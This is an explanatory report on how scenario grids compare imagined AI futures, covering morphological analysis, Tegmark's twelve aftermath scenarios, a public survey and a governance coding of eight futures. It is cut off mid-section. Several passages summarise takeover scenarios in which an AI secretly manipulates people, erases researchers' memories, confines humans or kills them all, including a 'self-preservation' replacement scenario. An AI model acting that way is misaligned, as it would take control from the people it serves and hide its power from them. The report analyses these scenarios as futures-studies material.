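# Comparing AI Future Scenarios in Grids: How the Tables Are Built and When They Mislead

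## What a scenario grid is and what its cells can say

A scenario grid is a table that compares several imagined futures by answering the same questions about each. In grids about artificial intelligence (AI), the futures are ways the world might look after years or decades of further AI development, and the questions include who governs, whether people can leave, and how they get food and housing. The physicist Max Tegmark published a table of twelve such futures in 2017, and the UK government's set dates from June 2026. A dozen long stories are hard to keep in mind together, but a table lets readers look along a row to learn what one future is like, or down a column to see how all of them differ on one question.

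Scenario writing is older than AI policy. Herman Kahn introduced it at RAND, an American research institute, where he wrote about the consequences of nuclear war, according to *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007). In the 1970s Pierre Wack made it a planning method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. The 2007 paper lists 23 variations of scenario technique in eight families.

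### Scenarios and forecasts

Bishop and colleagues found more than two dozen definitions of a scenario in the literature. They define it as a description of a possible future state, a story of how such a state might come about, or both. Grid cells mostly describe states, because a cell has room for a condition ("one parliament governs") but hardly any for the events that led to it. Two futures with the same row may therefore have quite different histories, only one of them peaceful.

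A forecaster makes a claim that later events can prove wrong. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) says that a forecast's target usually has to be well specified, and that people must be able to tell unambiguously whether the forecast came true. It gives the example of a chart in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997, as one did.

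A scenario writer does not claim that the scenario will happen. If a scenario has an AI system governing the world in 2060, and parliaments are still in place that year, the scenario was not wrong. A critic can still object that it contradicts itself, or that the set of scenarios left out what actually happened. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accordingly class scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, separate from both statistical forecasting and forecasting by expert judgement.

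Scenarios and forecasts overlap. Bishop and colleagues count the expected future, which planners get by extending present trends, as a scenario too. Some scenario techniques also attach probabilities. In cross-impact analysis, experts estimate how likely each event is and how that likelihood would change if each of the other events occurred. A computer then runs the matrix many times to see how often each outcome occurs. Bishop and colleagues think it is almost impossible to estimate so many conditional probabilities validly. But a grid without probabilities gives readers no reason to think that one row is more likely than another, or that all the rows are equally likely, even though they take up equal space on the page.

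### A small grid

Here are three invented futures and three questions.

| | Who governs? | Can people move to another government's territory? | How do people get what they need to live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assembly** | One elected parliament for the whole world | No | The parliament pays everyone an equal income |
| **Patchwork** | About 150 national governments | Yes | People work for wages |
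| **Steward** | One AI system for the whole world | No | The AI system allots goods to each person |

Each row of a scenario grid is a future, and each column is a descriptor, a question that the author asks of every future. The answers that a descriptor allows are its values, and each cell normally holds one value. The Battelle Memorial Institute used the word "descriptors" in its scenario method, while writers on morphological analysis prefer "parameters". Some planners put the scenarios in the columns instead. The matrix that the Stanford Research Institute developed in the 1970s does this, and its rows are domains such as population, environment and technology.

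### Three ways to build one

The most common method uses two axes. Planners list the forces that might shape the future and, as Futuribles' *Scenario Building* explains, pick the two that are most important and most uncertain. They draw one force as a horizontal line and the other as a vertical line, label the opposite ends of each, and write a story for each of the four quadrants. Much of the method's appeal is that it is quick. It always produces four futures, each different from the others on at least one axis.

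Another weakness of the two-axis method is that a single axis can combine two questions, depending on how its ends are chosen. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, offers "Pace of AI Adoption" as an example of an axis, with "Rapid, equitable adoption" at one end and "Slow, uneven adoption" at the other. This axis combines speed with fairness, so it leaves out a future in which adoption is rapid and uneven. Bishop and colleagues, who otherwise admire the method, make the broader complaint that two dimensions can hardly capture what is uncertain about the future. According to *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, even planners of the same school interpret the method in significantly different ways.

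Morphological analysis allows more than two descriptors. The analyst lists as many as the problem needs, gives each a set of values, and writes out every combination that takes one value from each descriptor. The two-axis matrix is the smallest useful case. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky invented the method. In his *Halley lecture* at Oxford (Zwicky, 1948), he described the aim as a schematic view of all the possible solutions to a large problem, from which a more rational choice could follow. *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) reproduces his five steps: stating the problem concisely, finding all the parameters that might matter, constructing the box that contains every combination, scrutinising each combination against the purpose, and putting the best into practice.

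Suppose an analyst reduces the small grid to three yes-or-no descriptors, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If one government rules the whole world, there is no other government's territory to move to, so "yes" for world government cannot be combined with "yes" for movement. This exclusion removes two combinations, because the third descriptor can be either "yes" or "no".

| One government for the whole world? | Can people move to another government's territory? | Do people get a living without working? | Outcome |
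|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Excluded |
| Yes | Yes | No | Excluded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Assembly and Steward |
| Yes | No | No | No story yet |
| No | Yes | Yes | No story yet |
| No | Yes | No | Patchwork |
| No | No | Yes | No story yet |
| No | No | No | No story yet |

Six combinations survive. Three invented futures occupy two of them, and four have no story.

The consistency assessment is the step that struck out the first two lines. Zwicky examined every combination in the box, which is impractical when the box is large. Ritchey credits Russell Rhyne and Ute von Reibnitz, working separately in the 1980s, with the technique of checking pairs of values instead. His *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015) sets out the arithmetic that makes this less work for large boxes. *N* descriptors form ½*N*(*N* − 1) pairs, so the number of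 judgements grows roughly with the square of *N*, whereas the number of combinations multiplies with every descriptor added. Checking pairs saves no work with three yes-or-no descriptors, which have twelve pairs of values to judge and only eight combinations. With nine descriptors of four values each, 576 judgements are enough to sort 262,144 combinations.

Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for striking out a pair. A formal contradiction follows from the meaning of the words, as with the world government above, or as in a study of Swedish bomb shelters where "Only largest cities" was paired with a policy of equal shelter quality for everybody. An empirical incompatibility rests on what people know about the world. For example, nobody can at present prevent an earthquake, so a strategy of prevention is incompatible with that hazard. A normative constraint records what the group finds unwise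 or unacceptable. Ritchey wants analysts to label normative constraints openly. This matters in a grid of AI futures because a participant who finds rule by an AI system intolerable may mark it as incompatible with a contented population, which removes rows from the table as impossible when the objection is moral.

The check also catches ambiguous wording. If the analyst had asked only "Can people leave?", someone could have pointed out that a world government might set aside a region and leave its settlers alone. The two "yes" answers would then be compatible, and all eight combinations would survive. People notice the ambiguity only when someone has to judge the pair. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, calls this "garbage detection" and considers it one of the method's main benefits.

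A combination can survive the assessment and still be impossible, because values that are compatible in every pair may not all be compatible together. If there are two single beds, for example, any two of three guests can have one each, but all three cannot. How much the assessment removes depends on the subject. Ritchey reports that between 1 and 10 per cent of combinations usually survive, but that scenario models of the distant future often keep many more, since few developments can be ruled out with confidence over a long period. Most questions about advanced AI are of this kind, so an analyst should expect many combinations to survive and will have to choose among them on other grounds.

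*Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, which derives six classes of military scenario, lists a clear audit trail among the method's advantages, and a critic can find the pair that removed a given future and dispute it. The trail doesn't show whether a second group would strike out the same pairs, and in 1998 Ritchey was still planning trials to find out.

A third way to build a grid is to start with finished stories, draw up descriptors, and assign each story a value under each descriptor, which social scientists call coding. Tegmark's table can be read this way because it accompanies full accounts of his twelve futures. Starting with stories makes a large difference to the cells. In morphological analysis, every combination has a value for every descriptor before anyone writes a narrative, whereas a coder who starts from narratives will meet questions that the storyteller never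 considered. If Patchwork had described wages and parliaments at length but never mentioned borders, its movement cell would be unresolved, meaning that it has no single answer. The coder could leave it unresolved or guess. A guess would be one completion of the row, and a different coder could complete it in the opposite way without contradicting the story.

### What two cells allow a reader to conclude

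A filled cell may still support very few conclusions. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the comparisons that make sense on them, and its classification remains the usual starting point. Three of its scales matter for grids.

| Scale | What two entries can show | Example | A permitted statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Who governs: a parliament, national governments, an AI system | Assembly and Steward have different rulers |
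| Ordinal | Also more or less | Freedom to move: none, with a permit, unrestricted | Patchwork has more freedom to move than Assembly |
| Interval | Also how far apart | The calendar year in which a border closed | One border closed ten years before the other |

Stevens's fourth scale, the ratio scale, adds a true zero, as in counts and lengths, so that "twice as many" is meaningful. The scale of the data also determines which average an analyst may use. A table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* pairs nominal data with the mode (the most common value), ordinal data with the median, and interval data with the arithmetic mean.

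Most cells in a scenario grid are nominal. They support only a descriptive comparison, namely that two futures differ on a descriptor. An ordinal comparison ranks the futures from less to more, so it needs a single quantity that varies. "Who governs?" has no such quantity. Neither does UNDP's axis, where rapid but uneven adoption would be further along in one respect and further back in another. Even when futures can be ranked, the distances between ranks have no meaning. The step from "none" to "with a permit" may change people's lives far more or far less than the step from "with a permit" to "unrestricted", but the ranks would be the same. This also makes adding ranks together doubtful.

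More of something is not always better, so a higher rank on a scale doesn't by itself make a future preferable. Patchwork ranks above Assembly on freedom to move and below it on security of income, and a reader who wants to choose between them has to decide how much each is worth. Bishop and colleagues report that planners once commonly offered clients a best case, a worst case and a middle one, and that the practice died out because clients almost always chose the middle. This is a recollection from practice rather than an experiment, but it suggests that ranking whole futures can easily replace attention to what is in them.

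Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that its present-day users ignore both the criticisms made when it appeared and several decades of later work on data analysis. According to Penn State's *Attribute Measurement Scales*, the geographer Nicholas Chrisman argued in 1997 that geographic data need nine levels rather than four. Much of this dispute is about which calculations an analyst may run on real data. Someone reading a table of a dozen imagined futures calculates very little and needs only the basic part of Stevens's scheme, which is that ranking futures requires an order and measuring the gap between them requires a unit.

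### Identical questions, imagined cases

Political scientists have long compared small numbers of cases by asking the same questions about each. George and Bennett call this method structured, focused comparison. It is structured because the questions are the same for every case, and focused because the analyst examines only the parts of each case that those questions cover. The method guards against an old fault of case studies, in which an author chooses for each case the questions that show it to best effect.

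Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adapts the method to AI governance. Rost asks six questions about each of six arrangements, including American sentencing algorithms, the medical-device rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the voluntary commitments of AI companies. One question is whether an outside body can correct or halt the system. Rost rates each of the 36 answers on an ordinal scale of strong, adequate, strained or failing, using evidence about institutions. The FDA gets "strong" for accountability partly because it can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation. Sentencing tools get "strained" for legitimacy partly because the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld one whose proprietary method it could not verify. Rost made all the ratings alone and concedes that another analyst might differ on borderline cells, but both analysts could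 look up the evidence behind the disputed rating.

The only evidence about an imagined scenario is its text, whereas a researcher who lacks a fact about the FDA can check the records. If two coders disagree about whether people can leave Patchwork, they can reread the text, but if the answer isn't there, they have no other source to check. A coder who fills in the missing fact has written a new version of the scenario.

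A pattern across the rows also means something different when the rows are invented futures rather than real cases. Rost chose the six cases from arrangements in operation in 2026, explained why four others were left out, and named findings that would count against the paper's conclusions. Even so, Rost claims only that six cases can suggest a pattern, not establish a cause. Someone who invents futures can write whatever case the argument needs, and nobody can discover a future that breaks the pattern. In the small grid, both futures with a world government deny people the chance to move to another government. This is not evidence about world governments, because the wording of the descriptors guaranteed it.

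Real cases have these problems too. Rost's sample includes the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection of nuclear sites as an analogy, and the table lists its "AI capability" as "N/A". Yet the case is fourth of six in an order that is supposed to follow the growing gap in capability between AI system and overseer. Its rank depends on a value it doesn't have, which is easy to miss when the cases are listed in a column.

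### Two claims about grids

People who recommend grids claim that a table reveals things that prose hides. University of Udine's *Morphological Analysis* says the method will reveal key gaps in a field and stimulate people to invent alternatives that fill them. In the eight-line table above, for example, none of the three stories combines many governments, closed borders and a guaranteed living, though nothing in the descriptors rules that future out. Adding a column can also reveal hidden differences between stories. Assembly and Steward both provide for everyone, but a column for who controls that provision would distinguish an income that voters can defend at the next election from goods that an AI system can withdraw.

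The opposing claim is that grids create false equivalence by leading readers to treat two futures as alike, or at least comparable, because they have the same entry or the same amount of space. In the yes-or-no table, a world with an elected parliament and a world under an AI system fall on the same line, and every cell on that line is correct. Ritchey's remedy for a value that is too coarse is to split it, and here a column for the kind of ruler would separate the two worlds. But the grid's maker must already suspect the difference to add that column, and after enough splitting, every future has its own values and the columns no longer group anything.

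Both claims are partly about how people use grids, so an invented example cannot settle them. The claim about gaps needs cases in which someone used a grid to find a future or a difference that the writers had missed, and the find mattered, since a line may be empty only because nobody has a use for it. The claim about false equivalence needs evidence that readers treat futures as equal when their entries are equal, and that they do so more often with a table in front of them than with the stories alone.

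## Tegmark's twelve futures and their table of questions

In chapter 5 of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) asks readers what they want the world to be like after people have built AI as capable as themselves. He opens with seven questions. Do you want superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the human level? Should humans still exist, be replaced by machines, merge with them, or live on as uploads (minds copied into software)? Should humans or machines be in control? The other four are whether AIs should be conscious, whether to maximise good experiences or minimise suffering, whether life should spread into space, and whether future beings need a purpose that the reader can sympathise with. Tegmark then describes twelve "aftermath" scenarios. He recommends answering the questions both before and after reading the scenarios, and says that the list is incomplete and many of its entries lack detail.

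### The twelve futures

| Future | Does a superintelligence exist? | Who or what is in control? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Libertarian Utopia** | Yes, many | The AIs | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and AIs live side by side, and the only rule protects private property |
| **Benevolent Dictator** | Yes | One AI | The AI watches everyone, enforces strict rules and gives people a life of luxury |
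| **Protector God** | Yes | One AI, in hiding | The AI makes people happier through interventions they do not notice |
| **Zookeeper** | Yes | One AI | The AI keeps some humans, much as people keep pandas |
| **Conquerors** | Yes | One or more AIs | The AIs kill all humans |
| **Descendants** | Yes | AIs | Humans die out gradually and contentedly, raising robotic children |
| **Gatekeeper** | Yes | Humans, with one exception | The AI stops anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise leaves people alone |
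| **Enslaved God** | Yes | The humans who confine the AI | The AI produces wealth and technology that its controllers use well or badly |
| **Egalitarian Utopia** | No | Humans | People abolish property, robots make goods for free, and everyone has a guaranteed income |
| **1984** | No | A human-made bureaucracy | A global surveillance state bans some kinds of AI research |
| **Reversion** | Not any more | Humans | People farm, fish and hunt with early medieval technology |
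| **Self-Destruction** | No | Nobody | Humanity kills itself first, for example with nuclear or biological weapons |

The answers in the table above come from the chapter's prose. The book also has two tables, one that describes each future in a sentence or two and one titled "Properties of AI Aftermath Scenarios". The table above is not a copy of either, and Tegmark may have answered some of the questions differently.

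Even a simple question, such as whether a superintelligence exists, can have more than one answer. In the summary that closes the chapter, Tegmark lists Gatekeeper among the futures that prevent superintelligence, although the Gatekeeper is itself a superintelligence. Both descriptions are correct, because its purpose is to prevent the creation of another one. But a reader who counts the futures with superintelligence will get eight from the table above and seven from the summary.

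Reversion gets a "no" for superintelligence, although one existed earlier in the scenario. The one-sentence description mentions only a return to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish. In the full account, the people who control a superintelligence called Prometheus first take over the world. An engineered pandemic then cuts the population to about 100 million and kills everyone who knows anything about science or technology. Robots raze the cities, and a thermonuclear explosion destroys Prometheus. A reader who likes the idea of an Amish-style society may feel differently after learning how it came about.

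Tegmark's table lists Egalitarian Utopia as having no superintelligence, but he gives little support for that answer. He took this future from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* and remarks that the novel never explains why nobody has built a superintelligence, though he cites a lack of incentives in the closing summary. He also doubts that the society would last, since continued progress may eventually produce a superintelligence and turn this future into one of the others. Enslaved God could likewise end with the AI breaking out or humanity destroying itself. Some of the twelve futures are therefore possible stages of one history, which the table's rows do not show.

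### Whose happiness, and when

In the Benevolent Dictator scenario, most people find their lives highly fulfilling. Some would like more say over their society but keep quiet because they know that challenging the AI would be suicidal. Others get whatever they ask for and find life pleasant but meaningless. In a column on whether humans are happy, "yes" would describe the majority and "mixed" would describe the spread, but neither would show that some of the discontented are afraid to speak.

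The answers in the happiness column also depend on how happiness is measured. The people who built this dictator made sure that it would not simply maximise reported happiness, since it could do that by putting everyone on a morphine drip. It works from its own, more complicated notion of human flourishing. Someone filling in the column would have to choose between that notion and what the inhabitants say. The choice also matters in 1984, where most people do not miss what a superintelligence could give them, but only because the state has deleted the whole idea from its records.

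Zookeeper could get either answer. In the main version, the humans feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. Tegmark also gives one paragraph to an alternative version, in which the designers told the AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. There, the AI confines them to a "happiness factory" with virtual reality and recreational drugs. Both versions are labeled Zookeeper, so a single table entry can fit only one of them.

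For Descendants, the answer depends on the date. The last humans consider themselves the most fortunate generation ever, but after they die the question applies to no one. Tegmark points out that over billions of years this future differs from Conquerors only in how the last human generations fare and what they believe will come next. If a grid describes the world after the last human has died, "not applicable" is the right entry for both futures, so the two rows match and the grid omits the one difference that people care about. The grid's maker could prevent this by putting a date in the heading.

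The word "humans" also leaves out other beings whose welfare Tegmark takes seriously in the chapter. Nothing in Libertarian Utopia stops a vindictive person from making an uploaded copy of an enemy and torturing it. The AI in Enslaved God may suffer, or may feel nothing. Tegmark regards a universe without consciousness as arguably the worst outcome imaginable, but he leaves open whether the AIs in Conquerors are conscious. That scenario could be the outcome he fears or a civilisation with worthwhile lives, so a coder who entered "yes" or "no" under consciousness would be adding a detail that Tegmark doesn't supply.

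### Holding power and feeling in control

Protector God shows that the phrase "humans in control" is ambiguous. Its AI, which is close to all-knowing and all-powerful, is designed to intervene only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny, and many of them doubt that it exists. Tegmark suggests that such an AI might have given Hitler a fatal stroke in the 1930s, or might plant ideas for useful inventions in people's sleep. It may also hold back human technology so that nobody can detect it. These people are in control if the phrase means feeling in control, but not if it means holding power, since the AI can reverse what they do and they would put it down to luck.

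"Partly" would be a defensible entry for Protector God, because the AI lets people make most of their own decisions. It would be just as defensible for Gatekeeper, but for a different reason. The Gatekeeper only stops people from building a superintelligence, though it may secretly erase researchers' memories to do so. It leaves all other decisions to people and would not stop them from driving themselves extinct. The Protector God can interfere with any decision. A grid with "partly" in both cells would wrongly equate a narrow ban with a general power to overrule people.

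The word "humans" is also ambiguous in this column. "Yes" is the right answer for Enslaved God, but the humans may be a handful of people who use the AI to build a decent society or to keep everyone else as slaves. "Yes" is also right for 1984 if the alternative is control by an AI. Yet Tegmark describes a leaderless system whose rules nobody can change or even challenge, so no particular human is in control. The next section replaces this column with separate questions about government.

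### A vote among twelve labels

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, ran a public survey asking which of the twelve futures people preferred. It also asked when, if ever, AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, and repeated several of the book's questions about what people want. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 participants. SuperSummary's *Life 3.0*, a commercial study guide, reports that Egalitarian Utopia was the favourite in a poll by Tegmark, but gives no percentages.

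The 14,866 people who answered the survey were not a random sample. Anyone could take it, and the invitation came with publicity for the book, so people already interested in Tegmark or in superintelligence were presumably more likely to answer. A random sample of that size would have a 95 per cent margin of error of at most about 0.8 points on any percentage, but that margin does not account for self-selection, and recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would not have corrected it. The results describe the people who answered, and I would not use them to estimate what any wider public wants.

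The respondents may also have been voting on different things. The survey page offered them a cheat sheet and recommended chapter 5 to anyone who wanted more detail. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) gives the short descriptions from the book almost word for word. Respondents who read only those descriptions would not have known about the pandemic in Reversion, and they would have had to imagine who the controllers were in Enslaved God, where the result depends on them.

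People who preferred Egalitarian Utopia may have wanted a guaranteed income, the end of property, or a world without superintelligence, or they may have been drawn to the word "utopia". The scenario also overlaps with Gatekeeper, which Tegmark introduces as a way to keep the egalitarian society going indefinitely. If each person had one vote, supporters of that society would have had to choose between the versions with and without a Gatekeeper, and either version could have lost to a future that fewer people wanted. A count of favourites also misses people's reservations. Tegmark's friends and colleagues reached no consensus when he discussed the futures with them, and people who liked a future tended to dislike some part of it.

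The survey's questions about separate features are easier to interpret. One is about who should be in control *if* superintelligence arrives, so people who hope it never does can still give a sensible answer.

### Five worlds, one question at a time

Conditions of this kind can organise a whole set of futures. In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak use a flowchart in which the answer to one question determines which question comes next. They borrowed the idea of five named worlds from Russell Impagliazzo, who in 1995 used it to describe the possible answers to some unsolved problems in the theory of computation.

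Their definitions amount to three questions:

1. Does AI run out of steam fairly soon? If it does, the world is AI-Fizzle, where AI disappoints much as nuclear power did, and no further question arises.
2. If it does not, will civilisation recognisably continue?
3. Is the result good or bad for people? Where civilisation continues, the good result is Futurama and the bad one AI-Dystopia. Where it does not, AIs have become something like an alien species, and they either look after humans (Singularia) or cause their extinction (Paperclipalypse).

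Branching avoids having to ask how superintelligent AIs treat people in AI-Fizzle, where there are none. A grid would need a cell for that question, marked "not applicable". Branching also helps when the same question means different things in different worlds. Aaronson and Barak think regulation hardly matters in AI-Fizzle. In Futurama, its purpose is largely to keep the world from turning into AI-Dystopia, partly by preventing a few companies or governments from concentrating power. In Paperclipalypse, anything short of the most draconian measures might be futile. A column for "strength of regulation" would put all three worlds on one scale.

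The flowchart's weakness is its last question, which requires a verdict. Futurama and AI-Dystopia start from similar technical assumptions, and Aaronson and Barak concede that some people might call Futurama what others would call AI-Dystopia. When the physicist John Preskill asked in the comments where a world of cyborgs would fit, Aaronson replied that it was probably part of Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers being a cyborg heaven, hell or neither. A grid could have had a column for whether people become cyborgs and left the judgement to the reader. Another commenter, Isaac Grosof, objected that the line between Singularia and Paperclipalypse depends on what happens to humans, whereas he cares whether any beings have joyful and fulfilling lives. The "humans happy" question has the same problem, and using a flowchart doesn't solve it.

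Impagliazzo's worlds were mutually exclusive because they corresponded to mathematical conjectures. Aaronson and Barak don't claim that their five worlds are mutually exclusive. They chose extreme cases, assigned no probabilities, and allow that the real world may be a mixture or may move from one to another.

### The list without its definitions

In May 2026 the BlazeTV host Pat Gray read twelve possible outcomes of AI on air. Blaze Media's *MIT’s AI future scenarios range from ‘Star Trek’ utopia to human extinction* (2026) credits them to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Tegmark is a professor, and does not name him or his book. Seven of the labels are Tegmark's, but four of those seven now mean something noticeably different.

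| Label | In *Life 3.0* | In the 2026 broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| **Gatekeeper** | Interferes as little as it can while preventing a rival superintelligence | Controls all technology, at the cost of freedom |
| **Protector God** | Hides, and preserves people's feeling of control | Guards humanity against threats to its existence |
| **Zookeeper** | Keeps humans who lament their fate | Keeps humans comfortable, as in a nature reserve |
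| **1984** | A human-led state that blocks superintelligence | A surveillance state that an AI creates |

These changes would alter entries in a grid. In the 1984 scenario, the state now comes from an AI, whereas before it was the means of preventing one. Protector God no longer hides, so the scenario that best illustrated the difference between holding power and feeling in control no longer shows it.

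The broadcast list replaces Enslaved God, Conquerors, Descendants, Reversion and Self-Destruction with a "cyborg enhancement path", a "self-preservation replacement scenario", an "apocalyptic future", a "boredom scenario" and an "oops scenario". The self-preservation scenario is close to Conquerors, since AI eradicates humans who are in the way of its goals. The apocalyptic and "oops" futures are also about AI that people fail to control, so three of the twelve futures share this theme. Boredom is now a separate future, whereas in the book it was one of the drawbacks of Benevolent Dictator.

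Gray was reading from a list, so the changes may be someone else's. A podcast released the day before, Up Against Reality's *12 Ways AI Ends the Human Era* (2026), links to a YouTube video called "MIT Explains the 12 Possible Endings for AI", and that title may be the source of the credit to MIT. The podcast also links to Tegmark's book and the institute's cheat sheet, so its listeners could check. The user intercst opens an online forum thread, *MIT Professor*, by saying only that they particularly like "Human Zoo". The next person finds 35 minutes too long and asks for a summary. Another reworded list follows, this time with Tegmark's name on it.

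The broadcast list leaves out every future in which people themselves prevent superintelligence, whether by banning the research, giving up the technology or destroying themselves first. Listeners would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing, because the list still has twelve items and still runs from utopia to extinction. The first of Tegmark's seven questions was whether the reader wants superintelligence at all, and the new list has almost no options for someone who doesn't.

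## Four governance questions put to Tegmark's futures

The column in Tegmark's table on whether humans are in control combines several questions about government, including who makes the rules, whether anyone can escape the rule-maker, who decides whether people have food and housing, and whether people know who has power over them. The grid below covers these four questions separately for eight of the twelve futures. The coding is this report's own, so readers who doubt an entry can check it against the description that supports it.

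### Where the questions come from

Political scientists have long argued about how to find out who governs. In *Who Governs?*, Robert Dahl (1961) recorded who got their way in decisions about urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. The first descriptor follows him in treating as the ruler whoever gets their way on the rules that bind everyone, whatever title they hold. But an imagined future contains only the few decisions its author describes, so some entries rest on a single sentence.

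The idea of exit options comes from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that when a firm, a party or a state begins to serve people badly, they can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave often makes a complaint more effective, but exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, whose service stayed poor even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to lorries, and the railways could draw on public money, so losing customers did not force them to improve.

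The grid's exit column records whether people can escape the control of whoever governs them. A "yes" therefore doesn't mean that those who stay have a good government. It should also require a real ability to leave, since someone with a right to leave may have nowhere to go if no other country will admit them.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is relevant to material provision. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never gives an order, because the master could interfere at any time and nothing would stop him. He calls this domination. If two people receive identical meals, one from a supplier bound by law and the other from a supplier who can stop tomorrow, on Pettit's view only the second is dominated. So material provision involves both how people get what they need and whose decision that depends on.

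Some critics think Pettit counts too much as unfreedom. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could subjugate his neighbours but has no wish to and keeps to himself. Kramer argues that if the giant is practically certain never to interfere, his strength takes little or nothing away from the neighbours' freedom. The dispute matters for AI rulers because some of Tegmark's AIs are designed to be gentle giants. A coder can fill in the column without settling the dispute, because the entry records whose decision the supply depends on but leaves readers to judge how bad that dependence is.

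The last descriptor, visible power, draws on the sociologist Steven Lukes, whose *Power: A Radical View* (1974) described three ways of exercising power. One side may win an open dispute, which is what Dahl looked for. It may keep an issue off the agenda so that no dispute begins. Or it may shape what other people want, so that they never object. Critics ask how an observer can know that contented people would really want something else if they never say so. The column avoids this difficulty by recording only whether people can see who or what rules them, so it doesn't show how the ruler has shaped their wishes.

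### Four codes for unresolved cells

A cell can lack a single answer for several reasons, and the reason determines what a reader may do about it. The grid uses four codes.

| Code | When it applies | Case | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Not stated** | The text does not address the question | Whether people can leave Egalitarian Utopia | A further detail from the author |
| **Left open** | The text raises the question and allows more than one answer | Whether the controllers in Enslaved God use its wealth for everyone | A choice between versions |
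| **Disputed** | The text gives the facts, but readers classify them differently | Whether the AI in Gatekeeper governs | A sharper definition of the descriptor |
| **Not applicable** | The question assumes something that doesn't exist in that future | How people get food after Conquerors | Nothing |

"Not stated" always means not stated in a particular text, so someone who reads only the one-sentence descriptions will use this code more often than someone who reads the whole chapter. "Left open" is a stronger claim, because the coder has to point to a passage that allows both answers. Conn's summary of Enslaved God includes such a passage, which says that the wealth can serve good or bad ends, depending on the human controllers.

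Replacing all four codes with a single word would save space but lose information. For example, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a range of AI risks using the same dimensions. For gradual loss of control, it enters "Variable" under competency, entity and order. "Variable" could mean that different versions of the risk have different answers, that the answer changes as events unfold, or that the answer is uncertain. A reader comparing this risk with another would need to know which meaning applies.

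### The coded grid

In the coding, "people" means biological humans. Each row covers the period when the arrangement in its title is in place, which for Conquerors means after the AIs have killed everyone. The evidence is Conn's short descriptions and the details of the book reported in the previous section and the paragraphs below.

| Future | Who governs? | Can people get out from under whoever governs? | Do people get what they need to live? | Can people see who or what rules them? |
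|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benevolent Dictator** | One AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Egalitarian Utopia** | Humans | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| **Gatekeeper** | Disputed | Not stated | Not stated | Left open |
| **Protector God** | One AI | No | Not stated | No |
| **Enslaved God** | The humans who confine the AI | Left open | Left open | Not stated |
| **Zookeeper** | One AI | No | Yes | Yes |
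| **1984** | A human-led state | No | Not stated | Yes |
| **Conquerors** | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Of the 32 cells, 17 have an answer. Only the Benevolent Dictator and Zookeeper rows are complete. In both futures, one AI openly runs everything, so Tegmark had to describe what it does with people.

Most entries in the first column follow directly from the descriptions. "Humans" is a weak entry for Egalitarian Utopia because it rests on the absence of a superintelligence and doesn't specify whether a parliament, a council or a president governs. The Gatekeeper cell is disputed, although the facts are clear. People make every decision except one, which is a good reason to enter "humans". But the AI's ban binds every government, no electorate can repeal it, and technological progress is "forever stymied", in Conn's words, so a coder could reasonably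 enter "one AI".

The answers in the exit column depend heavily on its wording. In Benevolent Dictator, the AI divides the Earth into sectors that make many of their own laws, and people can move between them. But the bans on making weapons, evading surveillance and building a rival AI apply in every sector, so nobody can leave the AI's rule. The answer would be "yes" if the column were about leaving local laws. Hirschman's account also suggests that moving between sectors gives people less leverage than it seems to. If everyone left the pious sector, the AI would learn that the sector's rules were unpopular, but it would lose no income and would not have to respond.

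Zookeeper gets "no" because its humans are permanently confined, and 1984 does because its state is global. In Protector God, an almost all-powerful AI can reach people anywhere. They are also unlikely to look for a way out of a rule that many of them don't believe exists.

Under material provision, Tegmark's dictator has abolished poverty, his egalitarians receive a guaranteed income, and his zookeeper supplies the bare necessities. Gatekeeper is harder to code. It has many helper robots, but many people could still be poor if only a few own them. Tegmark introduces this AI as a way to preserve the egalitarian society, which is some reason to enter "yes". But the AI would not stop people from abandoning that society, so the cell remains "not stated".

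The visibility column's entry for Zookeeper is an inference. The humans in that scenario lament that they live like zoo animals, which they could hardly do without knowing about the keeper. The "yes" for 1984 is doubtful. People under an Orwellian state know that it watches them, but when the state erases the idea of superintelligence, it exercises what Lukes would call power of the third kind, which the column was not designed to cover. Gatekeeper is "left open" because the AI may enforce its ban secretly, by erasing researchers' memories.

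The entries also depend on who counts as "people". In a passage from the book quoted on the site Quotewise, Tegmark remarks that the AI's confinement in Enslaved God could also be called solitary imprisonment. If the AI counted as a person, the exit cell could no longer be a single "yes", even in the version where every human is free to go.

### Formal rule and actual influence

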